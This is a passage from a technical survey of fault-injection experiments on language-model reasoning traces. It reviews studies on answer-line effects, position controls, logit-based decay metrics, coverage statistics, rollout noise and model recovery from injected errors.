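The choice of comparison site can matter just as much. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses a detector to flag steps where the model seems to jump ahead through hidden computation. Cutting a trace at these steps did less harm than cutting it elsewhere, contrary to what the researchers expected. The difference was 0.161 when compared with cuts at random steps, but only 0.046 when compared with cuts two steps away. Much of the larger difference may come from position, because a random cut may leave much more or much less of the trace intact than a cut at the flagged step, whereas a cut two steps away leaves almost the same amount.

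Moving the cut from just before the jump to just after it also changed the result. In the 73 traces where both cuts were possible, the cut before the jump scored −0.027 relative to neighbouring cuts (indistinguishable from zero), while the cut after it scored +0.137.

### When the last line gives the answer

Studies disagree about whether early or late faults do more harm. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a small error in the first step substantially lowers accuracy. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, claim that later errors do more harm, which they call "late-stage fragility". They injected wrong numbers into four-step GSM8K solutions and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model continue. Accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points after a fault in step 2, 29.6 after one in step 3 and 51.7 after one in step 4. However, an appendix to the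 same paper gives nearly equal losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numerical faults at these steps.

The content of the last step may explain some of these late effects. In many collections of worked solutions, the solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia shows that this line can account for almost all the harm that late faults appear to do.

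Garcia divided GSM8K solutions into thirds and corrupted the steps in one third at a time by swapping operators, adding 1 to numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". The other two thirds stayed intact. A model then read the solution and answered the question. For Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, accuracy was as follows:

| Corrupted part | Answer line present | Answer line removed |
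|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97% | 89.7% |
| Final third | 21% | 92% |

When the answer line is kept, the model seems to rely entirely on the final third of the trace. When it is removed, the accuracy loss from late faults shrinks from 0.76 to 0.04, and faults in the middle reduce accuracy the most. The paper says it compared 300 matched problems, but elsewhere it gives the same loss of 0.76 for a set of 100, so the results with and without the answer line may not cover the same problems.

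Removing the answer line can have side effects. In one version, Garcia replaced it with a placeholder ending "Let me verify this computation", and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. A plainer placeholder prevented most of these added minus signs, but accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from 60.6% to 27.3%. Among the 76 problems that the model answered correctly in both formats, late faults reduced accuracy by 97.4 points with the answer line and 10.5 points without it. This comparison is cleaner but less representative because it excludes problems where the model needed the line.

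The result also held for competition mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 63 points of accuracy from late faults when the solution ended with its boxed answer, and 3 points when it didn't.

Garcia next varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, using 300 problems per condition for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. The models' accuracy was:

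| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The answer line affected accuracy more than the reasoning did, but the models still used the reasoning. When the answer line was correct, it almost completely compensated for corrupted reasoning. The paper's estimate that reasoning has an effect of only 1 to 5 points applies to this case, where the model can copy a correct answer. When the answer line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and about 31 in the larger.

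In further tests with correct reasoning and a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer 63% of the time. Mistral-7B did so 98% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B did so every time if one ignores stray minus signs. These models could answer only about 5% of the questions without the worked solution, so they depended on it, but mostly on its last line.

The effect nearly disappeared in the largest model Garcia tested. On the same 100 problems, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer line 59% of the time, its 14-billion-parameter relative 6% and its 32-billion-parameter relative 1%. This line was less forceful than the one that misled Qwen 2.5-7B every time. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the newer Qwen3-14B still followed the wrong line 48% of the time in a related test. The 32-billion-parameter result also comes from one model, which could already answer 30% of the questions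 without a solution.

The location of the wrong answer also mattered. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

Qwen 2.5-3B could largely disregard the steps when reading a finished solution, but similar steps helped it reach an answer when it wrote its own. When Garcia interrupted the model as it wrote, it answered correctly 1.5% of the time before the first step, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after finishing. The earlier results therefore don't mean that the models had settled their answers before reasoning.

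The warning therefore applies mainly to in-place edits, because a regenerated continuation discards the original answer line. The paper presents one of its experiments as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but their added-mistake test used regenerated continuations, so the criticism applies much less to that test's results. A fault in the last step is an exception, since that step often contains the answer itself. This could explain some of the late-stage fragility that Zhang and colleagues report. The faults in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* stopped at the 75% mark, which would usually avoid the problem.

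### Three controls for position

The first of three controls that Garcia recommends for any study comparing positions is to ask the questions without any reasoning. If the model does about as well as it does with the trace, an unchanged answer after a fault reveals little about the altered step. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested would fail this control on ARC Easy, where writing a trace didn't raise its accuracy. Qwen 2.5-3B passes it on GSM8K, scoring 97% with the trace and 6% without it. On 60 synthetic problems that Garcia designed to be hard to solve without reasoning, the same model scored 18.3% with a solution and 8.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

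Garcia holds that a study can't support conclusions about position unless it passes the question-only control. That seems too strict when faults change answers, because the LogiQA results of Lanham and colleagues suggest that a trace can influence answers while barely improving accuracy. The control is essential for interpreting an unchanged answer, but it matters less when the answer changes.

The experimenter should also record where each trace states its final answer and repeat the test with that statement removed, because the format can greatly affect the results. In the synthetic problems, early steps define the quantities that later steps use, and the last steps never state the answer. The pattern on these problems was the reverse of the one on GSM8K. Corrupting the first third of the trace reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 80% to 3.3%, while corrupting the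 final third reduced it only to 70%.

Garcia takes the reversal as evidence that sensitivity follows the answer text. But the early steps of the synthetic problems contain quantities needed for the answer, not the answer itself. The simpler explanation is that a model with no answer to copy has to use the reasoning, which depends on those quantities. The two sets of problems also differ in difficulty and structure, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than removing the answer line from the same solutions.

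Finally, the experimenter should test early, middle and late positions, and report the results for all three. An experimenter who corrupted only the final third of the GSM8K solutions would have found a large effect and had no reason to suspect its source. Testing all three positions without the format control wouldn't have been enough either, because the results would have seemed to confirm that the final third mattered most.

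### A peak near the end of the trace

Accuracy changes only when a fault changes the model's answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026) measure smaller effects using logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. They alter one step, delete all later steps and compare the logits for the correct answer with those for the highest-scoring alternative.

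The standardised margin, LD, is

LD = (highest logit for a correct answer − highest logit for any other token) ÷ *S*,

where *S* is the average spread of the model's logits on unaltered traces. The final score, called normalised logit difference decay or NLDD, is the percentage of the margin that the fault removes:

NLDD = 100 × (LD without the fault − LD with the fault) ÷ |LD without the fault|

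Suppose *S* is 3, the correct answer has a logit of 18, and its closest rival has a logit of 12, so LD is 2. If the fault changes the logits to 15 and 13.5, LD falls to 0.5 and the score is 75. A score above 100 means that a wrong answer now has a higher logit than the correct one, and a negative score means that the fault has increased the correct answer's lead. *S* is the same in every term, so it cancels out of the final score. Dividing by the original margin puts the models on a common scale.

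For GSM8K answers that take several tokens, the researchers measure only the first token. If a model tokenizes numbers digit by digit, changing the answer from 76 to 78 might barely affect this measurement, because both numbers start with 7.

Ye and colleagues tested three models on three tasks, with 100 examples per task. In the first task, the model had to give the next closing bracket in a sequence such as "[{<", and the faults included a wrong count of open brackets. The second task, PrOntoQA, consists of logic puzzles about invented creatures, where one fault replaced "Every wumpus is a zumpus" with "No wumpus is a zumpus". The third was GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where one fault was 15 × 2 = 32. They excluded faults to which the model assigned a much lower probability than the original text.

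| Task | Model | Accuracy | NLDD | Step with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 steps) | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96.7 | 6 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% | 96.1 | 5 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 61.5 | 6 |
| Brackets (12 steps) | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 3.0 | 11 |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 47.2% | 9.5 | 11 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 12.5 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA (16 steps) | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 20.6 | 16 |
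| | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% | 84.3 | 16 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | −52.5 | 11 |

The June 2026 version of the paper still gives the first two PrOntoQA scores the other way round in its prose, with 84.3 for Llama and 20.6 for DeepSeek. The prose is probably wrong, because the summary table and the detailed table, which includes confidence intervals, both give DeepSeek the higher score.

Ye and colleagues call the step with the highest average score, or peak, the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70–85% of the way through the trace and argue that later steps contribute little or even do harm. The nine peaks in the table average 82%, but they range from 63% to 100%, and only three lie between 70% and 85%. Two are at the last step of PrOntoQA, so there are no later steps that could show a decline. In the text, Ye and colleagues give GSM8K six steps instead of eight, which would put two more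 peaks at the last step.

The design itself could produce a late peak. In the pen trace, suppose the experimenter changes 96 to 98 in step 2, cuts the trace there and asks for the answer. The model still has to subtract 20 and may return to the question to do so. If the experimenter instead changes 76 to 78 in step 3 and cuts there, the model can copy 78. After a fault in step 4, it can still read the correct 76 in step 3, so the score will probably fall again. The peak would mark the step where the answer first appears, even though the model needed the earlier steps to get there.

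The paper acknowledges part of this problem. A low score may mean that the model barely relies on the altered step, or that earlier steps already determined the answer. The peak therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the last 15–30% of a trace can be safely deleted. A better test would cut the original and altered traces at the same point, as the True-Thinking Score does, and record where the answer first appears. If the peak moved with the answer, its position would reflect the layout of the trace more than a general limit on reasoning.

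Gemma's result on PrOntoQA needs a different explanation. The model answered 99% of the questions correctly, but corrupting a step increased the correct answer's lead by about half on average, giving a score of −52.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's answers are causally disconnected from its reasoning. But complete disconnection should give a score near zero, so altering and cutting the trace had a considerable effect, though in an unexpected direction.

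The kind of fault may be partly responsible. PrOntoQA answers are either true or false, so changing "every" to "no" could make "false" more likely on questions where "false" is correct. Deleting the later steps could also make the correct answer more likely if those steps had lowered Gemma's confidence. Separate scores for true and false answers, and a test that removes the later steps without altering the rest, would help distinguish these explanations.

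## How much has been tested, and how certain is the result?

Engineers use the word "coverage" for two different measures in fault injection. *Site coverage* is the share of possible sites and fault types that the experiment has tried. *Tolerance coverage* is the probability that the system handles a fault correctly, given that the fault occurred. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, an experiment could try every site and find that the answer survives only 10% of the faults.

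### Two kinds of coverage

Engineers began to measure tolerance coverage because spare parts don't help a computer that can't switch to them. *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems* (Bavuso, 1979) divides coverage into detecting a fault, locating the faulty part and recovering from it. Bavuso dates the idea's use in reliability analysis to work by Roth and colleagues in 1967. In his model of an aircraft computer, going from eight memory modules to ten made total failure more likely. The model counted a module failure during recovery from an earlier fault as fatal, so the increase probably came from having more modules that could fail during recovery.

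*Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) credits Bouricius, Carter and Schneider with the classic mathematical treatment of coverage, published in 1969. Arlat and colleagues later made coverage a function of time, *C*(*t*), the probability that the system has handled a fault by time *t*. Experiments tend to underestimate eventual coverage, because a system might still handle a fault after the experiment stops. Trace experiments have a similar cut-off, because a model can correct an error in writing only if the experimenter lets it continue. Reports of tolerance coverage therefore need to state how long a continuation the experimenter allowed.

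For a reasoning trace, the definitions become:

- site coverage = pairs of site and fault type tried ÷ pairs possible
- tolerance coverage = P(the answer is the one the model would have given without the fault | a fault is present)

A 30-step trace and three types of fault make 90 pairs of step and fault. Putting a wrong number into ten of the steps tests 10 of the 90 pairs, which is a site coverage of 11%. If the answer stays the same in nine of the ten tests, the estimated tolerance coverage is 90%.

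High site coverage means that the experimenter has tried nearly all the faults on their list. The list may still be unrealistic, the experimenter may have run each test too few times to detect a modest effect, and testing one fault at a time doesn't show whether two steps back each other up.

High tolerance coverage means the answer usually stays the same despite faults of the kind injected. The model may still have used the steps and repaired the errors. Because coverage is an average over steps, it can also be high when a single step is decisive.

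### How many faults to inject

When a system has too many possible faults to try them all, engineers inject a random sample. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, complained that published experiments never stated how much confidence such samples deserved, and worked out how many faults a given level of confidence requires. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, give the same formula:

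*n* = *N* ÷ [1 + *e*²(*N* − 1) ÷ (*t*² *p*(1 − *p*))]

Here *n* is the number of faults to inject, *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the acceptable margin of error and *p* is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The constant *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. If *p* is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample.

Ruospo and colleagues applied the formula to a small image-recognition network with 17,174,144 possible faults. For an error margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the formula requires 16,625 injections, about a thousandth of the possible faults.

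When *N* is large, the required sample size hardly depends on it. At 95% confidence, a five-point margin of error requires 385 faults and a ten-point margin requires 97. For a 150-step trace with one possible fault per step, the formula gives 109 and 59. But these numbers assume that each fault has a fixed outcome, so that trying all 150 would leave no uncertainty. A language model that picks tokens partly at random can give different answers after the same fault, so 385 and 97 are the safer figures.

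The formula is for estimating one overall rate. Ruospo and colleagues object that researchers also use samples of this size to find the most vulnerable parts of a network. They argue that the formula isn't suited to this because it treats every fault as equally likely to cause a failure. In their example, only 27 of the 16,625 sampled faults would land in the network's first layer. Estimating a separate rate for every bit position in every layer would take 4,885,760 injections, nearly 300 times as many. They reduced this to 207,837 by predicting which bit positions were unlikely to matter, since a rate close to zero takes fewer tests to estimate.

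Reasoning traces have the same problem on a smaller scale. Spreading 385 faults over 150 steps gives two or three per step, far too few to show which steps matter.

### Weighting the results

An experimenter who samples some kinds of step more heavily than others, as in the stratified designs described earlier, has to correct for it afterwards. Suppose a 150-step trace contains 10 planning steps, 120 calculations and 20 checks, and the experimenter tries ten sites of each kind:

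| Kind of step | Steps in the trace | Sites tried | Answers changed | Estimated steps that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Calculation | 120 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Checking | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 150 | 30 | 6 | 17 |

The raw failure rate is 6/30, or 20%, but planning steps make up a third of the sample and only a fifteenth of the trace. Weighting the failure rate for each type of step by the number of such steps in the trace gives 17/150, or 11.3%, which raises the estimated tolerance coverage from 80% to 88.7%.

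The weighted figure is still uncertain, because 12 of the 17 steps come from a single changed answer among the calculations. If that answer had stayed the same, the estimate would have been 3.3%. If one more had changed, it would have been 19.3%. Any further tests should target the calculations. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) covers the general problem of estimating coverage from samples like this one.

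Schirmeier and colleagues show how much results can change when tests are not weighted. A bit flip has the same effect at any moment between when a value is written and when it is next used, so engineers often run one test to represent all of those moments. Some count every test equally, even though one may represent seven moments and another seven million. For one benchmark program, coverage was 53.8% when tests were counted equally and 87.1% when they were weighted by the number of moments they represented.

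The zero for checking steps is also uncertain. If 3 of the 20 checks would change the answer, ten random picks would miss all three about 10% of the time. In general, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 60 trials without a failure, it could still be near 5%, because (1 − 0.049)⁶⁰ is about 0.05.

Sixty rollouts from one altered trace share a question, a trace and a fault, so they are not independent tests of how faults in general affect the answer. If all sixty keep the original answer, that particular fault probably changes it less than 5% of the time, but the result puts no such limit on faults in other steps or traces. To put a limit on the rate across all faults, an experimenter needs sixty separately sampled faults, preferably on sixty different questions.

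### Longer traces look more tolerant

Schirmeier and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't use coverage to compare programs. Their example is a tiny program that prints "Hi" and uses 16 bits of memory for 8 processor cycles. A single bit can therefore flip in 128 ways, and 48 of these spoil the output, so coverage is 1 − 48/128, or 62.5%. They then add four instructions that do nothing to the start of the program. It now runs for 12 cycles and has 192 possible faults, but the same 48 spoil the output, so coverage rises to 75% with no improvement in the program.

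Schirmeier and colleagues found the same effect in real software. Protective code raised the coverage of one benchmark program from 87.1% to 98.8% but made it run more than thirty times as long. The number of faults that caused a failure rose more than fivefold, so the protected version was worse. They recommend comparing the total number of harmful faults, which an experimenter can estimate by multiplying the failure rate in a sample by the number of possible faults.

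Wordiness can raise tolerance coverage in the same way. If faults in 6 of a trace's 30 steps change the answer, tolerance coverage is 80%. Adding 30 sentences that restate the question raises it to 90%, though the answer still depends on the same six steps. Studies that compare models or prompts by the percentage of decorative steps have this weakness whenever one model or prompt produces longer traces. Reporting the number of steps that affect the answer alongside the percentage would expose the problem.

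The argument for counts depends on the assumption that more steps bring more faults, as longer runs do in hardware. That is reasonable if every step has some chance of containing a fault. But if an attacker alters exactly one randomly chosen sentence per trace, padding does make the answer safer, and the percentage is the right measure.

### Noise from rollouts

Because a model's answer can change without any fault, an experimenter has to compare how often the original answer comes up with and without it. Each of those rates comes from a limited number of rollouts. With 50 rollouts on each side and rates near one half, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone typically moves it) is

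√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1.

With 50 rollouts on each side, a measured difference of 0.1 is weak evidence of a real effect, because differences smaller than about 0.2 are not statistically significant at the 5% level. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calculates that a true effect has to reach 0.28 before such a test will detect it 80% of the time. Detecting an effect of 0.1 equally reliably takes 392 rollouts on each side. The noise is smaller when the answer is nearly settled. At a rate of 0.1, for example, 50 rollouts can reliably detect an effect of about 0.17.

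Testing many steps produces more false positives. If a trace has 300 steps and none of them affects the answer, a test at the 5% level will still flag about 15. These will look convincing because the test flags only large chance differences, so each will seem to shift the answer's probability by about 0.2.

When there are many steps, the usual remedy for false alarms is to require stronger evidence for each one. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction does this to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tried it on simulated traces in which one step shifted the answer's probability by 0.2, looking for effects greater than 0.1. Separate tests with 50 rollouts found the right step about 40% of the time, but they also flagged a step in 14–25% of traces where no step had an effect. The correction nearly eliminated these false alarms but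 reduced the detection rate to at most 5%.

### Pooling neighbouring steps

The method in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gets more out of the same rollouts by combining those from neighbouring steps. It doesn't inject faults. The researchers cut the trace before a step and let the model continue 50 times, then do the same from just after the step. They call the difference the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

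*A* = *Q* − *V*

*V* is the probability of reaching the trace's original answer from just before the step, and *Q* is the probability from just after it. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a suspected error in a point's coordinates raised this probability from about 0.52 to 0.94, an advantage of 0.42. A similar sentence earlier in the trace, about a possible misreading of the problem, had no effect.

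The *Q* of one step is the *V* of the next, so the measurements form a single line along the trace. The researchers assume that this line is flat except for occasional jumps. A changepoint algorithm finds the set of jumps that best fits the data, with a penalty for each jump to avoid treating noise as jumps. It can then pool all the rollouts in a flat stretch. A stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts, and the difference between two such stretches has a standard error of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the difference between two single measurements.

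A step counts as *consequential* if the jump is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and the data place it at that step alone. Across four sets of traces, the algorithm found 17,310 jumps. Of these, 10,061 met the size criterion, and 7,563 of those also met the location criterion. The median size of the jumps that met both was 0.31. Some of the discarded jumps were presumably real, so the method undercounts. In simulations, it found a jump of 0.2 about three-quarters of the time and falsely flagged a step in fewer than one in 2,500 of the traces that had no jump.

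The researchers also split the 50 rollouts for each real step in half and ran the analysis on one half. The other half confirmed 97–99% of the consequential steps. It confirmed only 10–36% of the steps that separate tests had flagged, so most of those were probably noise.

The method's weak point is that it assumes the level stays flat between changes. When the researchers simulated a climb spread evenly over five steps, the method attributed the climb to a single step in 81% of cases. They estimate that such climbs occur in 4–13% of real traces, most often in long ones. The method also misses any change that the next step reverses, because a new level must last at least two steps to count.

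### How rare are consequential steps?

The researchers used small Qwen3 models, which have an optional thinking mode that makes their reasoning much longer. With the mode off, 1.8% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's steps were consequential on problems from five mathematics collections, and 2.3% were consequential on problems from a sixth. With it on, the figure was about 0.5% on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

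Much of that drop comes from the length of the traces. Without thinking mode, the model produced 2,425 consequential steps in about 1,800 responses, or 1.3 per response. With thinking mode, it produced 617 in 731 responses, or 0.8 per response. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions were different, but the percentage fell much more than the number per response did.

With thinking mode off, almost every response to an AIME problem had at least one consequential step. Responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH problems were less likely to have one, which matches the paper's prediction.

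A hint in the question had a similar effect. The researchers gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model, in thinking mode, 100 real accounts of personal disputes and asked it whether the writer was in the wrong. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the responses. When the question mentioned an expert who thought the writer was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time.

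Models may still depend heavily on their reasoning despite these low rates. Advantage compares a step with what the model would probably have written anyway, so a predictable step scores close to zero however much the answer depends on it. Suppose the model writes the step 12 × 8 = 96 from the pen trace in 99% of runs and then always answers 76, and that in the other 1% it gets the product wrong and never answers 76. Then *V* is 0.99, *Q* is 1 and the advantage is 0.01, far below the threshold, even though the answer depends entirely on the step.

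The paper derives a formula that connects the two ideas. If π is the probability that the model writes this exact step, the difference between writing it and writing something else is

*A* ÷ (1 − π).

In the example, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1. The researchers didn't measure this second quantity, because it requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same. A fault that changes 96 to 98 comes closer to measuring it, since it forces an unlikely alternative that the experimenter chose. Advantage is better suited to finding the steps in a trace where the model could easily have gone another way.

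Thinking mode increased the share of responses in which the correct answer was the likely outcome at every step, from 24% to 61%. The researchers take this to mean that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But a rollout from the beginning includes all the reasoning the model then writes. A high success rate from that point shows that the model reliably solves the problem when it reasons, but not whether it could do so without reasoning.

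### What a thorough test costs

Running 100 rollouts for each sentence of a 144-sentence trace, about the average length in *Thought Anchors*, takes 14,400 continuations. Each continuation starts partway through the trace, so together they contain roughly as much text as 7,200 complete traces. Each additional type of fault requires another 14,400 continuations.

Longer traces require even more continuations. With thinking mode on, the median AIME trace in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* had about 300 steps, so sampling 50 continuations per step takes 15,000. Detecting an effect of 0.1 at each step separately would take 392 per step, or 117,600 in total.

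When the number of rollouts is limited, running one at each of many sites, spread over many traces, gives a better estimate of tolerance coverage than running many at a few sites, because repeating a test at one site provides no information about the others. Finding which steps matter in a particular trace, however, requires many rollouts per step.

A compromise is to test every sentence roughly and then retest those with the largest apparent effects. For the 144-sentence trace, 20 rollouts per sentence take 2,880 continuations. Retesting the top ten sentences with 400 rollouts on each side takes another 8,000. The total of 10,880 is about three-quarters of the number needed for the full test, and the retest can reliably detect an effect of 0.1 in those ten sentences. The retest must use fresh rollouts because the ten sentences probably ranked highest partly by chance. The first round will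 also miss some important sentences, because its standard error is still about 0.16 with 20 rollouts on each side.

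## Why can the answer survive a fault?

Suppose an experimenter changes 12 × 8 = 96 to 12 × 8 = 98 in the pen trace, lets the model continue, and still gets the answer 76. This result has at least six possible explanations, and only one of them would justify concluding that the model wasn't using the multiplication.

| Explanation | How it would look in the pen problem | Test that picks it out |
|---|---|---|
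| The step did no work | The altered step was a remark about the price of pens | The answer stays the same even after the experimenter rules out everything below |
| Another step holds the same information | The check in step 4 still contains 96 | Alter both steps together |
| The model corrects the fault openly | It writes that 98 is wrong and 12 × 8 is 96 | Read the later steps |
| The model corrects the fault silently | It writes 96 − 20 = 76 without comment | Look for the right value returning without any mention of an error |
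| The model answers from the question alone | It works out 76 from the boxes and pens and ignores the trace | Ask without a trace, or hide the question while the model answers |
| The wrong path reaches the same answer | It writes 98 − 20 = 78, then slips again and ends on 76 | Carry the altered value through by hand, and compare the result with the later steps |

An answer can survive a fault in one step when a second step contains the same information, which is a case of overdetermination. Some faults can't change the answer at all, and these are the counterpart of equivalent mutants in mutation testing.

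Silent correction and answering from the question are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the model gives the right number without comment. Hiding the question helps only if the trace doesn't repeat the question's facts. A model can correct "12 × 8 = 98" from the line alone, but to correct "the shop has 98 pens" it needs information from elsewhere. To test whether the model goes back to the question, an experimenter should therefore put the fault in a line of the second kind and remove from the other steps any facts that would let the model correct it.

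### Recovery in nine reasoning models

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata used about 2.9 million continuations to measure how often models recover. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 problems from mathematics olympiads, 231 from science and 326 from logic, and all nine models had already solved every one.

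The researchers cut each model's trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and made one of seven changes:

- add a correct step written by another model;
- paraphrase all the reasoning so far;
- scatter random characters through the last step;
- replace the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia;
- add a wrong step;
- insert an invented mathematical fact;
- replace the last step with the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

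The model then continued its own trace eight times. The researchers counted it as robust on a problem if at least five continuations reached the correct answer.

Most models came close to a perfect score on most of the changes. The smallest model recovered least often in every case, and early changes generally did more harm than late ones. The clearest numbers come from an extra test on the logic problems, in which the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps from the 30% mark onwards, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. Accuracy was as follows:

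| Model | One wrong step | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

Recovery depends much more on the model that continues the trace than on the model that started it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces after a change. The small model was robust on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, barely above the 65.3% it achieved on its own.

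These high rates of tolerance are weak evidence about whether the altered steps mattered. Even the smallest model had solved every problem, so the larger ones could probably redo a lost step easily. Most of the changes also left all the earlier reasoning intact. The small model's 63.4% is hard to interpret because the series has no figure for zero wrong steps, and a weak model that has solved a problem once may fail on a second attempt even without a fault.

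### What expressions of doubt do

Models often wrote something like "Wait" right after a change to their reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label each of the next 20 sentences for whether it expressed doubt. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share jumped after every kind of change except paraphrase, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that went on to reach the right answer.

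A model can express doubt without having found an error. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, then checked the step and accepted it.

The researchers tested whether doubt helps by adding the word "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. When the change was an unrelated opening, the share of problems on which models were robust rose by 20.5 percentage points for changes at the 10% mark and by 6.7 points for changes at the 90% mark. For wrong steps and invented facts, the gain was about one point at most, but most models already recovered from these, which left little room for improvement. The paper calls doubt a central recovery mechanism, but its evidence is stronger that doubt helps models return to the topic than that it helps them correct false statements.

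*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) finds a similar split in four models that aren't specialised for reasoning, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Across 27,568 continuations, inserted statements of uncertainty steered the models away from wrong paths. But the models were poor at detecting errors as they wrote, and fixed fewer than 40% of errors even when they had the error's location.

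### When the answer changes for the wrong reason

A changed answer doesn't prove that the replaced step mattered, either. An experimenter might replace a step with the opening of an unrelated, essay-like trace about, say, bias in machine learning, and the model might then get the problem wrong. Adding "Wait" corrected many of these answers, even though it restored none of the step's content. In those cases, the model failed because the unrelated text had diverted it from the problem, not because the step's content was missing.

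Paraphrase provides further evidence, because it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change even though the rewritten traces kept their meaning. The researchers confirmed this match in meaning by comparing 100 of the traces with the originals. Only 7.6% of the sentences after a paraphrase expressed doubt, half the normal share. When the paraphrase came at the 10% mark, four of the five models examined wrote traces that were 59–61% shorter, although only the first few steps had been reworded. Von Recum and colleagues think the models continued in the paraphrase's more assertive style and so checked their work less. That is plausible, but a paraphrase changes many features of a text at once, and the experiment doesn't separate the loss of doubt from the other changes.

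The checklist for fair faults includes edits that keep a step's content true, which show how much harm comes from disturbance alone. An experimenter can also check whether the fault's content appears in the later text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that words introduced only by the fault reappeared more often in continuations that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ignored the fault. In the pen problem, an answer of 78 after the change to 98 suggests that the model used the altered number, while an answer of 41 would suggest that the edit disrupted its reasoning in some other way.

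### Why length and delay matter

Von Recum and colleagues report in their paper's summary that disturbances lengthened traces by up to 250%, to three and a half times their original length. Wikipedia paragraphs came close to that on average, lengthening traces by 218–239% depending on where they were inserted. Individual models ranged from 53% to 665%, with the largest increase in the smallest model. These figures exclude the inserted text.

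It is more useful to compare the correct step with the wrong step, because the same outside model wrote both. In eight of the nine models, a correct step changed the length of the trace by between −0.3% and 14%, and a wrong step lengthened it by 9–32%. Within each of these models the difference was 3 to 18 percentage points, which is a rough estimate of how much text the model added to deal with the falsehood rather than the interruption. The ninth model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much after either kind of step, so error repair can't explain its extra text.

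Recording the length of the text after the fault helps to separate explanations that lead to the same answer. One model might go straight from the altered step to the answer, 76, while another writes 400 words of checking first. The extra text is evidence that the second model reacted to the fault. A short continuation is weaker evidence that the first model ignored it, because a model may correct a fault without comment by writing just one number.

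Delay, the amount of text between the fault and the return of the correct value, is worth recording because an agent might act on the wrong value before correcting itself, for example by sending an email. Engineers record how long a computer takes to detect a fault for the same reason. Delay also matters when an experiment limits the length of a trace. If a 2,000-token trace grows by 239%, it reaches 6,780 tokens, and an experiment that stops at 4,000 would record any later recovery as a failure.

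### Open and silent correction

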